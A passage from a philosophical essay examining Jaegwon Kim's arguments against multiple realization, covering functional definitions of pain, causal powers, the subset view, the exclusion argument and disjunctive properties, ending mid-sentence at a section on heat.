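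Functionalists will object to the word "create". As David points out, they think they are describing a property that was there all along, and a definition can describe something without creating it. Whether M was there all along depends on how many properties one believes in. Lewis's abundant view implies that it was, while on Armstrong's sparse view it probably was not. The murder example gives no reason to switch from either view to the other.

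The comparison with the murder is also less exact than it looks. M is supposed to be a property of the octopus, and the closest thing to it in the murder story is Jones's property of being a murder victim. A coroner can establish that Jones has this property before the police have a suspect. It adds nobody to the list of suspects because it is not a person. But a statement that quantifies over the properties of an octopus describes the octopus, so it is at least a candidate for expressing a property. Kim is right that M is not a fourth realizer, but functionalists never said it was.

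David finds a different fault in the analogy. Kim's argument identifies the fact that the octopus has M with the fact that it has P₁ or P₂ or P₃. So the corresponding question about the murder is whether the fact that someone murdered Jones is the same as the fact that Smith, Gonzales or Wang did. David is inclined to say it is not, because "someone" covers everyone. If the butler, whom nobody suspected, turns out to be guilty, it is still true that someone murdered Jones but false that Smith, Gonzales or Wang did.

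The same gap exists for pain if the list of realizers is incomplete, as Fodor thought it always would be. Gozzano makes a similar point with voting. In a chamber of ten where everyone votes and a majority is half the votes plus one, any of 210 groups of six could form a bare majority. If the size of the electorate changed at every election, nobody could finish listing the possible majorities, yet what counts as a majority would stay the same. Gozzano concludes that scientists need second-order descriptions, because their explanations would never end without them. But Kim can accept this, since he does not object to using second-order concepts. He can also list every realizer that the laws of nature allow, however long the list becomes, and then the octopus cannot have M without having one of those realizers.

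David admits that he finds it hard to judge whether the two facts would then be the same. "Someone did it" and "Smith, Gonzales or Wang did it" plainly differ in meaning, but sentences with different meanings may still state the same fact, just as different concepts may pick out the same property. He cannot tell whether his objection concerns the facts or only the meanings. The same doubt seems to apply to Kim, who gives no test for when two facts are one.

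### What makes it true

Even if Kim is right about this, the octopus's being in pain is still a fact, though a disjunctive one. David suggests that functionalists could settle for that and not insist that M exists. Kim therefore goes further and denies that there is any such fact beyond the octopus's having P₂. Kim says the octopus is in pain in virtue of having P₂, so the fact that it has P₂ is the *truth-maker* of "the octopus is in pain", meaning what in the world makes that sentence true.

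David replies that truth-making cannot be just entailment. The long fact that combines all the octopus's properties (it has P₂, has three hearts, weighs four kilograms, and so on) entails that the octopus has P₂. If entailment were enough, this long fact would be the truth-maker for "the octopus has P₂", and by Kim's reasoning there would be no further fact of its having P₂. The realizer would then be eliminated along with M, which is absurd. Truth-making must therefore be stricter than entailment, but Kim does not say what it is.

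Kim could require that a truth-maker contain nothing irrelevant, which would exclude the three hearts. But P₂ alone is not enough to make the octopus be in pain. If octopuses had evolved so that P₂ made them look for crabs, an octopus with P₂ would not be in pain on the functional definition. The truth-maker therefore has to include the causes and effects of P₂ in octopuses, and Kim agrees that all pains share a pattern of causes and effects. If he denies that sharing this pattern amounts to sharing a property, he needs a reason other than that P₂ makes the statement true.

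### What "pain" would then mean

If "pain" expresses only a concept, Kim needs to say which concept it is. He says it is the functional concept of having some property that damage causes and that causes wincing. David asks how this functional concept is related to the concept of pain. If they are the same, the word "pain" should be synonymous with the long phrase. But the phrase contains the ideas of a property and of causation, and quantifies over properties, which seems far too sophisticated for a word that a three-year-old can use.

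Philosophers in this position usually say that the two expressions differ in meaning but pick out the same property, as "water" and "H2O" do. Kim can't say this, because on his view there is no single property for the two expressions to pick out.

The difficulty is greater for some functional definitions than for others. Some functionalists take the role of pain from the best available psychological theory, and others from everyday platitudes, such as that pain makes people wince. A definition from a psychological theory could hardly give the meaning of the ordinary word, since most people have never heard of the theory. Kim suggests that we can have one definition for a scientific concept of pain and another for the everyday concept. David has little objection to the scientific definition, since psychologists can define their terms as they like, but he still considers the everyday one very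 bold. Kim might do best to offer the everyday definition as an improvement on the ordinary concept rather than as an account of what people already mean.

### The order of the quantifiers

The usual functional definition has a technical flaw that affects Kim as much as his opponents. In the octopus example, R(F, s) stood for "F plays the pain role in s". But functionalists usually write only that damage causes F and F causes wincing, and leave out the creature. Most readers probably supply "in the creature concerned" without noticing.

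David argues that they are not entitled to. On the standard account of causation, to say that one property causes another is to state or imply a law, and laws are general. "Damage causes F" then means that any organism that suffers damage comes to have F. With "for every organism y" written as ∀y, the definition becomes:

> Pain(x) ↔ ∃F [F(x) ∧ ∀y R(F, y)]

According to this formula, x is in pain only if x has a property that plays the pain role in every organism. Neither P₁ nor P₂ qualifies, because damage does not produce P₁ in octopuses or P₂ in humans. Functionalists adopted their theory to allow for multiple realization, but if pain has different realizers, the formula implies that nobody is in pain. This follows whether we take the formula to define a property, as most functionalists do, or only a concept, as Kim does.

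David traces the mistake to a method named after Frank Ramsey and David Lewis. One takes a theory, such as "damage causes pain, and pain causes wincing", replaces the word "pain" with a variable, and puts "there is a property such that" at the front. Because the theory is tacitly about all organisms, putting this phrase in front of it commits us to a single property that plays the pain role in all of them, which is like saying that one woman is the mother of every child.

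Simply swapping the quantifiers would make matters worse. A human would then be in pain only if, for every organism, she had some property that played the role in that organism, so she would need the octopus's realizer as well as her own. To avoid this, David limits the generalisation to creatures built like x. He supposes that organisms belong to structure types, S, which determine whether some physical property can play the role in them:

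> Pain(x) ↔ ∃S {S(x) ∧ ∀y [S(y) → ∃F (F(x) ∧ R(F, y))]}

In words, x belongs to some structure type, and for every creature of that type, x has a property that plays the pain role in that creature. The woman with the burnt hand satisfies this because she has P₁, which plays the role in creatures with a human structure. The octopus satisfies it by having P₂. Both therefore count as being in pain, which is the correct result. David acknowledges that his formula is cumbersome.

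Sydney Shoemaker had proposed something simpler in 1981:

> Pain(x) ↔ ∃F [F(x) ∧ R(F, x)]

The octopus example used this form. It allows for multiple realization because it requires only that F play the role in x. David rejects it partly because a claim about x alone is not a law, so on the standard account it cannot be a causal claim. Treating it as an instance of a law about all organisms brings back the original problem. A defender of Shoemaker could answer that a law about octopuses is enough, but then the definition must again mention creatures of the same structure, as David's version does. Someone who thinks that one event can cause another without falling under any law doesn't need to mention those creatures and can keep the short formula.

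David's definition still contains the phrase "some structure type", so Kim could repeat that quantifying does not create properties. But David thinks it may have a better chance than Shoemaker's of surviving Kim's separate argument from causal powers, because it includes the structures that allow the realizers to have their effects.

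## Causal powers, and whether the argument spreads to other sciences

Kim's argument from causal powers appears in the same 1992 paper as his argument from jade, but it does not depend on samples or predictions. Kim starts from two principles about what mental states can cause and concludes that human pain and octopus pain do not belong to one scientific kind. The argument also worries philosophers with no special interest in minds, because it seems to apply to hearts, genes and temperature.

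### Two principles

What a thing can cause depends on some of its properties and not on others. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, borrows Fred Dretske's example of a singer who breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The glass breaks because of the shriek's pitch and loudness, not because of what the words mean. A property's causal powers are the contributions it makes to what a thing can cause.

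Kim's first principle, which he calls the Principle of Causal Individuation of Kinds, is that objects and events fall under one scientific kind, or share a property, in so far as they have similar causal powers. Chemists, for instance, class two nuggets as gold because the nuggets behave alike in acid and in the furnace, regardless of who owns them. Kim admits that a precise statement of the principle might be difficult and controversial.

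Under his second principle, the Causal Inheritance Principle, each instance of a mental property has exactly the causal powers of whatever realizes it on that occasion. So the pain of the woman with the burnt hand can make her drop a hot pan only because the firing of her C-fibres can. Kim doesn't claim that pain in general has the powers of C-fibre firing, which would be false of octopuses. He argues that if her pain could do something its realizer could not, new causal powers would "magically emerge" from the physical ones. Her pain would then move physical things in ways that no physical cause explains, and he thought no serious physicalist could accept that.

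With P₁ as the realizer of pain in humans and P₂ as its realizer in octopuses, the argument runs:

> 1. Things belong to one scientific kind only to the extent that they have similar causal powers.
> 2. Each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its realizer.
> 3. P₁ and P₂ have dissimilar causal powers.
> 4. So the woman's pain and the octopus's pain have dissimilar causal powers (from 2 and 3).
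> 5. So the two pains do not belong to one scientific kind (from 1 and 4).

Line 3 is Kim's reading of what his opponents say. When they call the realizers of pain wildly different, he thinks they must mean that the realizers differ in what they cause, since only that sort of difference matters to science. He also notes that Fodor had accepted principles close to both of Kim's. If the argument works, pain divides into as many scientific kinds as it has realizers.

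Line 5 does not by itself show that pain is a mere concept, since not every property marks out a kind. Marian David finds that Kim's reasoning relies on a stronger premise, that a real property must have a unified set of causal powers. With that premise, Kim can deny that there is a property of pain, because the combined causal powers of P₁ and P₂ are not unified.

The strength of this premise depends on what "unified" means. It might mean that all instances have exactly the same powers. But a brick and a car both weigh more than a kilogram, and by Kim's second principle each instance of this property has the powers of the object's exact weight, say two kilograms for the brick and two tonnes for the car. Those powers differ, so on this reading there would be no property of weighing more than a kilogram, which is hard to believe. A weaker reading requires only that all instances have some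 powers in common. The brick and the car do, since either would tip a balance against a one-kilogram weight. But on this reading Kim would have to show that the realizers of pain have no powers in common, and calling them "dissimilar" in line 3 does not show that.

### McClamrock's objection

Ron McClamrock (1993), in *Emergence Unscathed*, objects to a step that the numbered version makes look harmless. He is willing to grant that each pain has the powers of its realizer. From this Kim infers that pains with different realizers must go into different kinds, and McClamrock finds two claims in that inference:

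> Weak: Some causal kind includes the pains that P₁ realizes and leaves out those that P₂ realizes.
>
> Strong: Every causal kind that includes the pains that P₁ realizes leaves out those that P₂ realizes.

The weak claim follows from the inheritance principle, since anyone who sorted pains by everything they can do would separate the woman's from the octopus's. But Kim needs the strong claim, and for that he would have to assume that scientific kinds are always based on everything their members can do. McClamrock points out that astronomers sort orbiting bodies by mass, position and motion, and ignore what a body is made of and whether anything lives on it. This fits Kim's own first principle, which requires similar powers, not identical ones. Two things can be similar in some of their powers and dissimilar in others, so line 5 does not follow from line 4 unless the dissimilar powers are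 the ones that matter.

McClamrock complains that Kim discusses almost no actual science apart from the chemistry of jade, and he offers examples from computing. A variable in a running program may be in fast memory one moment and on disk the next, or compressed at one time and uncompressed at another. These physical states typically share nothing that distinguishes them from the states that hold other variables. A single variable in a single machine is therefore multiply realized, and programmers still explain what the program does by referring to that variable.

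His other examples are of the reverse case, in which the same physical state can belong to different higher-level kinds. Two identical stretches of DNA can be different genes if they lie at different places in the genome. A processor storing a number at some address may be finishing an addition or adding a letter to a line of text, and someone who knew only the physical operation could not tell which. A state that protects wounds in one octopus species might start a search for crabs in another with different wiring.

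Kim could reply that we can always find some abstract likeness between things, and that jadeite and nephrite are both hard and often green. McClamrock accepts that there may be no interesting causal classification that includes only those two minerals. But he thinks the kinds used successfully in genetics and computer science show that some multiply realized kinds are better causal classifications than jade. His objection therefore defeats Kim's general proof, which was supposed to cover every multiply realized state. His examples don't show whether pain is more like jade or more like an orbiting body.

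### The powers that realizers share

Sydney Shoemaker, in "Realization and Mental Causation" (2001), and Lenny Clapp, in a paper of the same year, gave an account of what a mental property might be if its realizers differ. Ronald Endicott's summary of Shoemaker's version in *Multiple Realizability* is that the causal powers of a mental property are a subset of the powers of its realizer. Philosophers call this the *subset view*. *The Subset View of Realization* also lists Jessica Wilson as a defender of the view and notes that Shoemaker credited Michael Watkins with the idea.

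Small letters for powers make the view easy to state. Suppose that both realizers make a creature protect its wound (a) and avoid whatever hurt it (b). In humans the realizer also speeds up the heart (c), and in octopuses it changes the colour of the skin (d). Then:

> P₁ confers {a, b, c}
>
> P₂ confers {a, b, d}
>
> Pain confers {a, b, c} ∩ {a, b, d} = {a, b}

Every instance of pain now confers the same powers, whatever realizes it. So pain passes Kim's test for being a kind and has a unified set of powers even on the strict reading of "unified".

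The subset view conflicts with the inheritance principle, because the woman's pain lacks power c, which its realizer has. But Kim defended the principle only by saying that the alternative is magic. A power would emerge from nowhere if the pain conferred something that its realizer did not, and {a, b} contains nothing that is missing from {a, b, c}. Kim overlooks the possibility that a property has fewer powers than its realizer and no new ones.

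New realizers can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. A robot whose state confers {a, b, e} would leave it unchanged. One whose state confers {a, e, f} would reduce it to {a}, unless avoiding the cause of harm is part of the definition of pain, in which case this robot is not in pain. The definition thus guarantees that some overlap always remains, but the overlap is useful to a scientist only if it contains more than the definition mentions.

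The example also assumes that the human and the octopus have the same power a. A woman guards a burn by cradling her hand, while an octopus uses boneless arms. Kim could insist on writing a₁ for her power and a₂ for the octopus's, and likewise b₁ and b₂, which would leave no overlap. To block this, defenders of the subset view have to count powers coarsely, by their results, as most people do when they say that diamond and hardened steel share the power to scratch glass, although its physical basis differs in the two materials. This is a reasonable way to count, but it is also the kind of abstraction that McClamrock was defending against Kim, so the set notation gives no independent support for it.

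### A new property, or a description of an overlap?

Someone may agree that P₁ and P₂ share a and b but doubt that {a, b} is a third property. Perhaps "pain" is just a convenient way to mention what the two properties share.

Colours raise the same doubt. Endicott reports a proposal by Stephen Yablo that a mental property is related to its realizer as red is to scarlet. Philosophers call red a *determinable* and its exact shades *determinates*. Carl Gillett and Brad Rives have argued that only determinates exist, partly because that view is more parsimonious. If a tomato's exact shade accounts for everything its colour does, there seems to be no need to count redness as a further property. By the same reasoning, P₁ accounts for everything the woman's pain does.

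A blog post, *Do Determinables Exist? (2)* (2006), records the reply that determinables exist because the causal powers that constitute them exist. If a property is nothing more than a set of powers, then whatever has a, b and c also has a and b. Recognising {a, b} as a property adds nothing to the world, so parsimony gives no reason to deny that it is one.

That seems right, but it also counts many other things as properties. The set {a, b, c} has seven subsets that contain at least one power, and so does {a, b, d}. Three of these subsets are common to both, so the two realizers yield eleven properties in total. Hardly anyone would want to study {b, c}. Less closely related things also have overlapping powers, since a brick and a cat can both dent a cushion. If every overlap is a property, then pain is one, but this is the abundant view again, on which nothing interesting follows from being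 a property.

A better case for {a, b} starts from explanation. Suppose a machine removes red tomatoes from a conveyor belt, whatever their shade. If it removes a scarlet one, "because it was scarlet" would be misleading, since it suggests that a crimson tomato would have stayed on the belt. "Because it was red" gives just what made the difference. Similarly, the woman's racing heart has nothing to do with why she cradles her hand, so an explanation that cites P₁ and all its powers contains more than it needs, while one that cites her pain, understood as {a, b}, contains exactly enough.

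Kim can accept the better explanation and still deny the extra property. He never objected to useful concepts, and he could say that the concept of red picks out the relevant aspect of a scarlet surface while the surface itself causes the effect. This would be harder to say if a and b always occurred together for a reason, such as a shared mechanism, because an observer who found a in a new animal could then expect b.

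### Rigid bodies, temperature and mirror-image brains

If multiple realization disqualifies pain as a real property, it should disqualify other things too. Kim isn't troubled by this in some cases, such as tables. It would be a bigger problem for him if physics relied on kinds with the same structure as pain, and Block thinks it does.

Rigidity is one of his examples. A diamond and a piece of glass are both rigid, but only the diamond's atoms form a crystal, and the two materials deform and break differently. As long as neither deforms or breaks, the law of conservation of angular momentum applies to both. This law explains, for instance, why a cyclist turns by leaning. So there is a causal law about rigid bodies, even though rigidity has more than one physical make-up, each with further laws of its own.

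Kim usually handles such cases with what Block calls the fragmentation strategy. He would replace the one law about rigid bodies with two laws that happen to be similar, one for crystals and one for glasses. The laws about particles are more accurate, because they also predict when a rigid body will stop being rigid. But Block sees no reason why this should show that the law about rigid bodies is not a real causal law. When a gas is heated in a closed container, there is a minute chance that its particles will happen to move so that the pressure falls, but few people would take this to show that heating a gas never raises its pressure.

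Temperature is even harder to split into separate properties. As Block notes, it seems to have one realization in solids, another in gases, another in plasmas and another in a vacuum. Yet these four interact. A hot solid warms a cool gas, and the radiation in an empty oven reaches the same temperature as the walls. A physicist who split temperature into four properties would need ten laws to say that heat flows from the hotter thing to the cooler, one for each pairing of the four, including each with itself.

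Kim's best reply would be that temperature is one physical property after all. Physicists can define the temperature T of any of these systems by how its entropy S changes with its energy E, when nothing else about it changes:

> 1/T = ∂S/∂E

This is a good reply, so his argument need not remove temperature from physics. But the formula doesn't specify what the system is made of, so it also shows that very different mechanisms can share a single quantity that appears in laws. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for pain, but that reflects the current state of psychology and neuroscience and doesn't follow from Kim's two principles.

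Genes and hearts are intermediate cases. Almost all organisms store their genes in DNA, which gives geneticists a common mechanism to study, though a stretch of DNA's position also helps determine which gene it is. Hearts are more varied, and an artificial heart may share little with a natural one except that it pumps blood. Kim could treat human hearts and octopus hearts as separate kinds, and cardiologists could still study human hearts as they do now.

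Block's strongest example for psychology is a brain and its exact mirror image. The second brain's molecules are mirror images of the first's, so they differ chemically, much as a left glove differs from a right one. A melatonin pill would affect the two brains differently, but their internal workings would follow the same neurological laws. So even if a human painkiller did nothing for a Martian, humans and Martians could still share a great deal of psychology, because a brain's response to a foreign chemical can vary while its internal organisation stays the same.

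### The exclusion argument

Kim's later book contains another argument about causal powers, which threatens to spread much further because it does not mention multiple realization. Philosophers call it the exclusion argument or the supervenience argument. Its premises, as Gozzano (2008), in *Levels, orders and the causal status of mental properties*, sets them out, are as follows:

The argument has four premises. Anything that has a mental property also has a physical property that guarantees the mental one (supervenience). If a physical event has a cause, it has a physical cause (closure). Mental properties are not identical with physical properties (irreducibility). No event has two sufficient causes unless it is genuinely overdetermined (exclusion).

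In a standard case of overdetermination, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Suppose the woman's pain makes her arm jerk back. The jerk is a physical event, so it has a physical cause, the realizer P₁. If her pain is not P₁, the jerk has two sufficient causes. Kim finds it incredible that every movement we make because of pain is overdetermined in this way, so he concludes that P₁ moves the arm and the pain does nothing. The way to restore the pain's effects is to give up irreducibility and identify the pain with P₁.

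Block questions Kim's argument against overdetermination. Kim says that if the pain and P₁ were both sufficient, the pain would move the arm by itself if P₁ were missing, and closure would fail. Block answers with the example of Cain strangling Abel. Suppose that for ten years both men had eaten other servings of the same foods, so that their bodies were made of different molecules. Cain could still have strangled Abel, and Abel would still have died. When we imagine that the particular molecules that caused the death were missing, we naturally imagine others in their place, not an event without any physical cause.

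### Does causation drain away?

The exclusion argument does not depend on its subject being pain. Digestion depends on chemistry much as pain depends on the brain, and chemistry depends on the physics of atoms. Gillett and Rives ask whether the argument extends to such cases in *Does the Argument from Realization Generalize?* (2001). If it does, the chemical properties of the stomach leave digestion with nothing to cause, atomic properties do the same to chemical ones, and so on down to the smallest particles.

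There may be no smallest particles. Block cites the Nobel-winning physicist Hans Dehmelt, who suggested that particles might contain smaller particles without end, and notes that many physicists doubted that the known elementary particles were fundamental. If matter has no bottom level, and each level takes over the causal powers of the level above, then no level keeps any causal powers and nothing causes anything. Kim had described this objection himself, using the image of causal powers that "drain away into a bottomless pit".

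Block applies this to a court case, where a tobacco company's lawyer could argue that if matter has no bottom level, cancer never causes death, so his client need not pay until physicists settle whether there is one. The lawyer is obviously wrong, because we know that cancer kills people even though we don't know whether matter has a bottom level. Block blames the exclusion principle for the error.

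Someone might compare the lawyer's argument with the old sceptical hypothesis that the world began five seconds ago, complete with false memories and fossils. If it had, cancer would not have caused any of the deaths we remember, but nobody gives up oncology because of that possibility. Block replies that endlessly divisible matter is a live scientific hypothesis, while a beginning five seconds ago is not. Also, before the atomic theory, educated people who believed that matter was endlessly divisible had no trouble finding out what causes what.

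A less secure step in the objection is the inference that if every level loses its causal powers to the one below, there are none anywhere. Block allows that whether this follows depends on how to reason about infinite series, but he thinks it makes no difference, because it would be just as absurd for the tobacco company's liability to depend on what logicians conclude as on what physicists discover. His argument is strong because we have far better evidence that cancer kills than that two levels can never both contain sufficient causes of one event.

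### Levels and orders

Kim denied that his argument spreads to other sciences. He distinguished *levels*, which rank things as wholes and parts, from *orders*, which rank the properties of a single thing. People, cells and molecules are at different levels. The woman's pain and the neural property that realizes it are at the same level, because she has both, but they are of different orders. Kim said that the exclusion argument applies only to orders. On his view, the causal powers attributed to her pain belong to another of her own properties, so people lose no powers to their cells. He added that wholes have powers that none of their parts have. For example, a ten-kilogram stone can break a window that none of its molecules could crack alone.

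Block concedes that this stops powers from draining out of people into their cells, but calls it a Pyrrhic victory. The woman has neurological, biochemical and atomic properties, as well as properties that concern the elementary particles in her brain. All of these are hers, and each kind depends on the next. Powers could therefore drain from her pain to the physics of her brain without leaving her level in Kim's sense. Kim admitted that the problem within a level remained.

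Kim's further answer relies on what he called *micro-based properties*. Something has such a property when it has certain parts, with certain features, in a certain arrangement. For example, if being water is having H₂O molecules as parts, these are the same property, so water cannot lose its causal powers to H₂O. He thought that the physiological properties that realize pain are also micro-based, so their causal powers do not drain to lower levels.

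Block answers that identity plugs the drain only where a property has a single make-up. Jade has two, and so does rigidity, on his account, and neither can be identical with two different arrangements of atoms. Kim would have to split them again, and then the defence against drainage would depend on the same fragmentation strategy that Block finds unjustified. Even water, he notes, is less uniform than "H₂O" suggests, because the molecules form rings with varying numbers of loose molecules inside. (Kim replied the same year, in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003), where he also reformulated the exclusion argument.)

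Gozzano doubts that the distinction between levels and orders can do what Kim wants, even before questions of identity arise. The firing of C-fibres is a property of the woman's nerve fibres, while having C-fibres that fire is a property of the woman herself. If pain and its realizer belong to different levels, because the fibres do the firing and she has the pain, Kim faces a dilemma. If he denies that dependence crosses levels, her pain could change while everything in her fibres stayed the same. If he accepts that it does, the exclusion argument applies across levels too.

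Kim would rather identify the realizer as the woman's property of having C-fibres that fire, which is at the same level as her pain. Gozzano replies that this property plays the pain role only because of what the fibres themselves do, so one level still depends on another. He takes a similar example from Gillett. A cut diamond scratches glass because its carbon atoms are bonded into a stable lattice, and those bonds are properties of the atoms rather than of the diamond. He also reports Thomas Bontly's objection that the exclusion principle does not require the two competing causes to be properties of the same object.

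Gozzano is right that Kim's argument needs dependence between levels, but one level can depend on another without the two competing as causes. "The atoms, bonded in this way, scratched the glass" and "the diamond, with its atoms bonded in this way, scratched the glass" look like two descriptions of one cause. If they are, the diamond still causes the scratch even though its atoms do. This defence works for a particular diamond, but it does not explain what diamond and hardened steel have in common when both scratch glass, because no single arrangement of atoms is present in both.

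Gozzano would identify mental properties with their realizers, which he thinks suits Kim's purposes better than treating them as second-order properties. He uses a metal disc hinged inside a ring to illustrate how one finds a realizer. Closing the disc stops an engine if the disc is a valve in the air supply, but turns on the current if it is a switch in an electric circuit. One can describe the disc's position without knowing which device it belongs to, but one needs a theory of the whole device to know what that position does. If Gozzano is right, the woman's pain keeps all the powers of her realizer, including c, but the octopus cannot have the same property.

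## Why the line between properties and mere concepts is hard to draw

Kim and his critics disagree about whether humans and octopuses share a property of pain partly because they have different standards for what a property is. A defender of the subset view can count any overlap in causal powers as a property, while Kim requires more. He holds that pain in general is only a concept but human pain is a real property. To defend this, he needs a standard that excludes pain in general but still admits human pain, which is hard to state.

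### Two extremes and the ground between them

On the abundant view, every concept picks out a property, so Kim's claim that pain is a mere concept is trivially false. On the strictest sparse view, only the properties of fundamental physics count. This excludes pain in general, but it also excludes human pain, because C-fibre firing is not a fundamental physical property. It also excludes jadeite and nephrite, the two real kinds that the word "jade" covers, along with water, acids and most of the rest of chemistry. Calling pain a mere concept in this sense no longer distinguishes it from its realizers, and that contrast was what made the claim interesting.

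Kim therefore needs something in between. In his 1992 paper, he describes properties as features "out there in the world" that belong to its causal structure, such as mass, energy, size and shape. He admits that this is a little vague, and it doesn't help much with nerve fibres, which are nothing like mass or energy. When he argues about particular cases, he appeals to similarity, shared causal powers and laws, all of which come in degrees.

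Whether chlorine atoms are similar enough to count as one kind depends on how much difference one is willing to overlook. Most have 18 neutrons, and the rest have 20. Both sorts behave almost identically in chemical reactions, but one is heavier, and a physicist with the right instrument can separate them. Causal powers don't give a sharp line either, because Kim says only that things share a property "insofar as" they have similar powers, which allows for degrees. He expects the laws of human psychology to be statistical, or to hold only when other things are equal. He says the same of human physiology and anatomy, so requiring strict laws would exclude the human heart as well as human pain.

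The three standards also depend on one another. Kim explains causal powers by laws, laws by projectibility, and projectibility by the similarity of the instances. His definition of the relevant dissimilarity, which he calls heterogeneity, doesn't break this circle. In a footnote, he says that two kinds are heterogeneous if and only if their disjunction is not a kind. On this definition, "jade is not a kind because jadeite and nephrite are heterogeneous" means that jade is not a kind because it is not a kind. This is very close to the circularity he accused Fodor of. Kim calls the definition only "one useful sense" of heterogeneity, so he is free to use another, but he doesn't say which one his argument requires.

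He could accept that the difference is one of degree, as Lewis did with naturalness, and claim that human pain is a more natural property than pain in general. That is plausible, and it justifies caution about giving one species painkillers tested on another. But pain in general can be less natural than human pain and still be a property, just as Ben Nevis is lower than Everest but still a mountain.

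Some of Armstrong's followers deny that the distinction comes in degrees. Bo Meinertsen (2020), in *Against Disjunctive Properties*, holds that every property is either sparse or abundant, but not both. He avoids giving examples of sparse properties, since physicists may later discover that a feature they considered basic is not, and uses stand-ins such as red, green, wet and windy instead. This makes the line sharp, but nobody can say with confidence which properties are sparse. The distinction cannot settle a disputed case like human pain unless we are willing to exclude everything outside physics.

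### A disjunction in one language and a single word in another

Needing "or" to say what something is does not clearly mark it as a mere concept, because whether a predicate is disjunctive depends on the vocabulary one starts with. We can say what jade is only by using "or", and the same may be true of pain. Roque Molina Marchese, in *Multiple Realizability and Disjunction for the Special Sciences*, holds that disjunctive predicates do not project into explanatory generalisations, and that this undermines the use of multiple realization to defend psychology's independence.

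Imagine a box of marbles, each of them either heavy or light and either red or blue. English has the simple words "heavy" and "red". Suppose that the speakers of another language also have a simple word for "heavy", but have no word for "red". They have the word "gleb" instead, which they apply as follows:

| Marble | Heavy? | Red? | Gleb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and red | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy and blue | Yes | No | No |
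| Light and red | No | Yes | No |
| Light and blue | No | No | Yes |

An English speaker will say that "gleb" is disjunctive:

> gleb = (heavy and red) or (light and blue)

But the other speakers can say the same of our word:

> red = (heavy and gleb) or (light and not gleb)

Both translations are correct for every marble in the box, so we cannot tell from the form of the definitions whether red or gleb is the real property.

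Creatures with our senses can see whether a marble is red but have to weigh it to find out whether it is gleb. A creature that could sense glebness directly would have to weigh a marble to find out its colour. Red surfaces also all reflect light in a similar way, while gleb marbles have nothing like this in common. That may well be a good reason to prefer red, but it depends on facts about light and surfaces, not on whether a definition contains the word "or".

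Kim agrees with much of this, since he says that properties are no more inherently disjunctive than classes are inherently unions. So neither Fodor nor Kim can support his position by pointing to the form of an expression, whether the single word "pain" or the long phrase "has P₁ or P₂ or P₃".

If no property is disjunctive in itself, one of Kim's remarks is puzzling. He warns functionalists that they cannot hide "the disjunctive character of pain" behind the phrase "the property of having a property" that plays a certain role, but pain would then have no such character to hide. Kim should say instead that pain's realizers are too unlike one another, however we describe them.

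Kim can still hold, as he did about emeralds and jade, that "P or Q" may or may not express a property when P and Q do. The class of properties is then not *closed* under disjunction, just as the prime numbers are not closed under addition, because 2 + 3 is prime but 3 + 5 is not. Writing 5 as "2 + 3" does not make it "inherently a sum". Mathematicians can say this because their test for primes does not depend on how a number is written. Five has no divisors except itself and 1, whether we write it as "5" or as "2 + 3". Kim needs a test for properties that is likewise independent of wording, and the one he offers is similarity, which brings back the problem of degrees.

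### Antony's cows and bulls

Armstrong thought he had a test, which was that a universal must be strictly identical in all its instances. Meinertsen reports that Armstrong called this principle a "powerful truism", and that in a 1978 book he thought it "laughable" to conclude that two objects are identical in some respect when one has only P and the other only Q. But someone who believes in disjunctive properties thinks the two objects do have something identical in them, namely being P or Q. Meinertsen admits that Armstrong gives no serious argument against this view in these passages, although the rest of his system supplies some reasons.

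Louise Antony (2003), in *Who's afraid of disjunctive properties?*, gave what looks like a counterexample. According to Meinertsen, she points out that English speakers have to say "cow or bull" where German speakers can use the single word "Kuh" for an animal of either sex. (The usual neutral word is "Rind", but the example works equally well with it.) The lack of a simple English word cannot affect what the animals have in common. Cows and bulls belong to the same species, which is a real common feature, and "cow or bull" picks it out.

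Meinertsen replies that Armstrong's principle concerns distinct properties, and that being a cow and being a bull are not distinct. To be a cow is to be female and a domesticated bovine, and to be a bull is to be male and a domesticated bovine, so the two properties overlap, and cows and bulls have something in common. A reviewer objected that this only moves the problem, since all these animals now share the property of being male or female. Meinertsen answers that being male is having certain chromosomes and being an organism, and being female is having certain others and being an organism, so these properties overlap too. He is happy to dissolve disjunctions like this "all the way down".

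The reply is ingenious, but such overlap is easy to find. Jadeite and nephrite are both silicates, so they share an ingredient. By this reasoning they are not distinct, and Armstrong's principle would not apply to jade. Any two states of living things overlap in being states of organisms, so the principle would not apply to pain either.

The cows and the jade still differ. All cows and bulls, and nothing else, are domesticated bovines, whereas jade shares being a silicate with quartz and many other stones. A useful test would be whether the cases share an ingredient that other things lack. If P₁ and P₂ have such an ingredient, then "has P₁ or P₂" picks out a real property despite the "or", and Antony and Meinertsen could both accept it. They would disagree only about whether to call it disjunctive.

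Meinertsen puts more weight on a different argument, based on truth-makers. Whatever makes it true that an apple is red also makes it true that the apple is red or green, so we don't need an extra property of being red or green. He concedes that this looks suspiciously easy, and that it counts equally against conjunctive properties, which Armstrong accepted. The marbles raise another problem. An English speaker can say that a marble is gleb because it is heavy and red, so glebness is nothing extra, but a speaker of the other language can say that it is red because it is heavy and gleb, so redness is nothing extra. We can therefore use the argument only if we already know which properties are basic.

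Meinertsen also considers Alan Penczek's example of a pigeon named Sophie, who has been trained to peck at red things and also at triangular things. She sees a red triangle and pecks. She would also have pecked if it had been a blue triangle or a red square, but not if it had been neither red nor triangular. Penczek concludes that she pecked because it was red or triangular, and that this disjunctive property had an effect. Meinertsen answers that Penczek has explained the peck without identifying its cause. In Meinertsen's view, explanations connect truths, and a true explanation may use "or" even if no disjunctive cause corresponds to it.

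Whether or not that is right, red things and triangular things have little in common apart from their effect on Sophie. *Kim's Functionalism* makes a similar suggestion about jade. David recommends asking whether the role that defines jade describes something the minerals share, or only something common to how we deal with stones we find hard to tell apart. If it is the latter, jade is probably just a concept. He thinks a similar argument about pain is fairly promising, because functional definitions mention sensory inputs and behaviour, which are also the public evidence we use to judge that a creature is in pain. But evidence for a thing can also be part of it. An injured octopus guards its arm even when nobody is watching, so this part of the role is not merely a feature of how we deal with octopuses.

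### Heat, mercy and what makes properties identical

Everyone discussed so far assumes that two different concepts can pick out one property. Kim relies on this assumption when he identifies human pain with C-fibre firing, since nobody could discover that identity by thinking about the word "pain". In *Properties, Concepts and Empirical Identity*, Nicholas Unwin (2021) doubts whether properties and concepts differ in this respect.

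His example is heat. Following Saul Kripke and Putnam, many philosophers would argue roughly like this:

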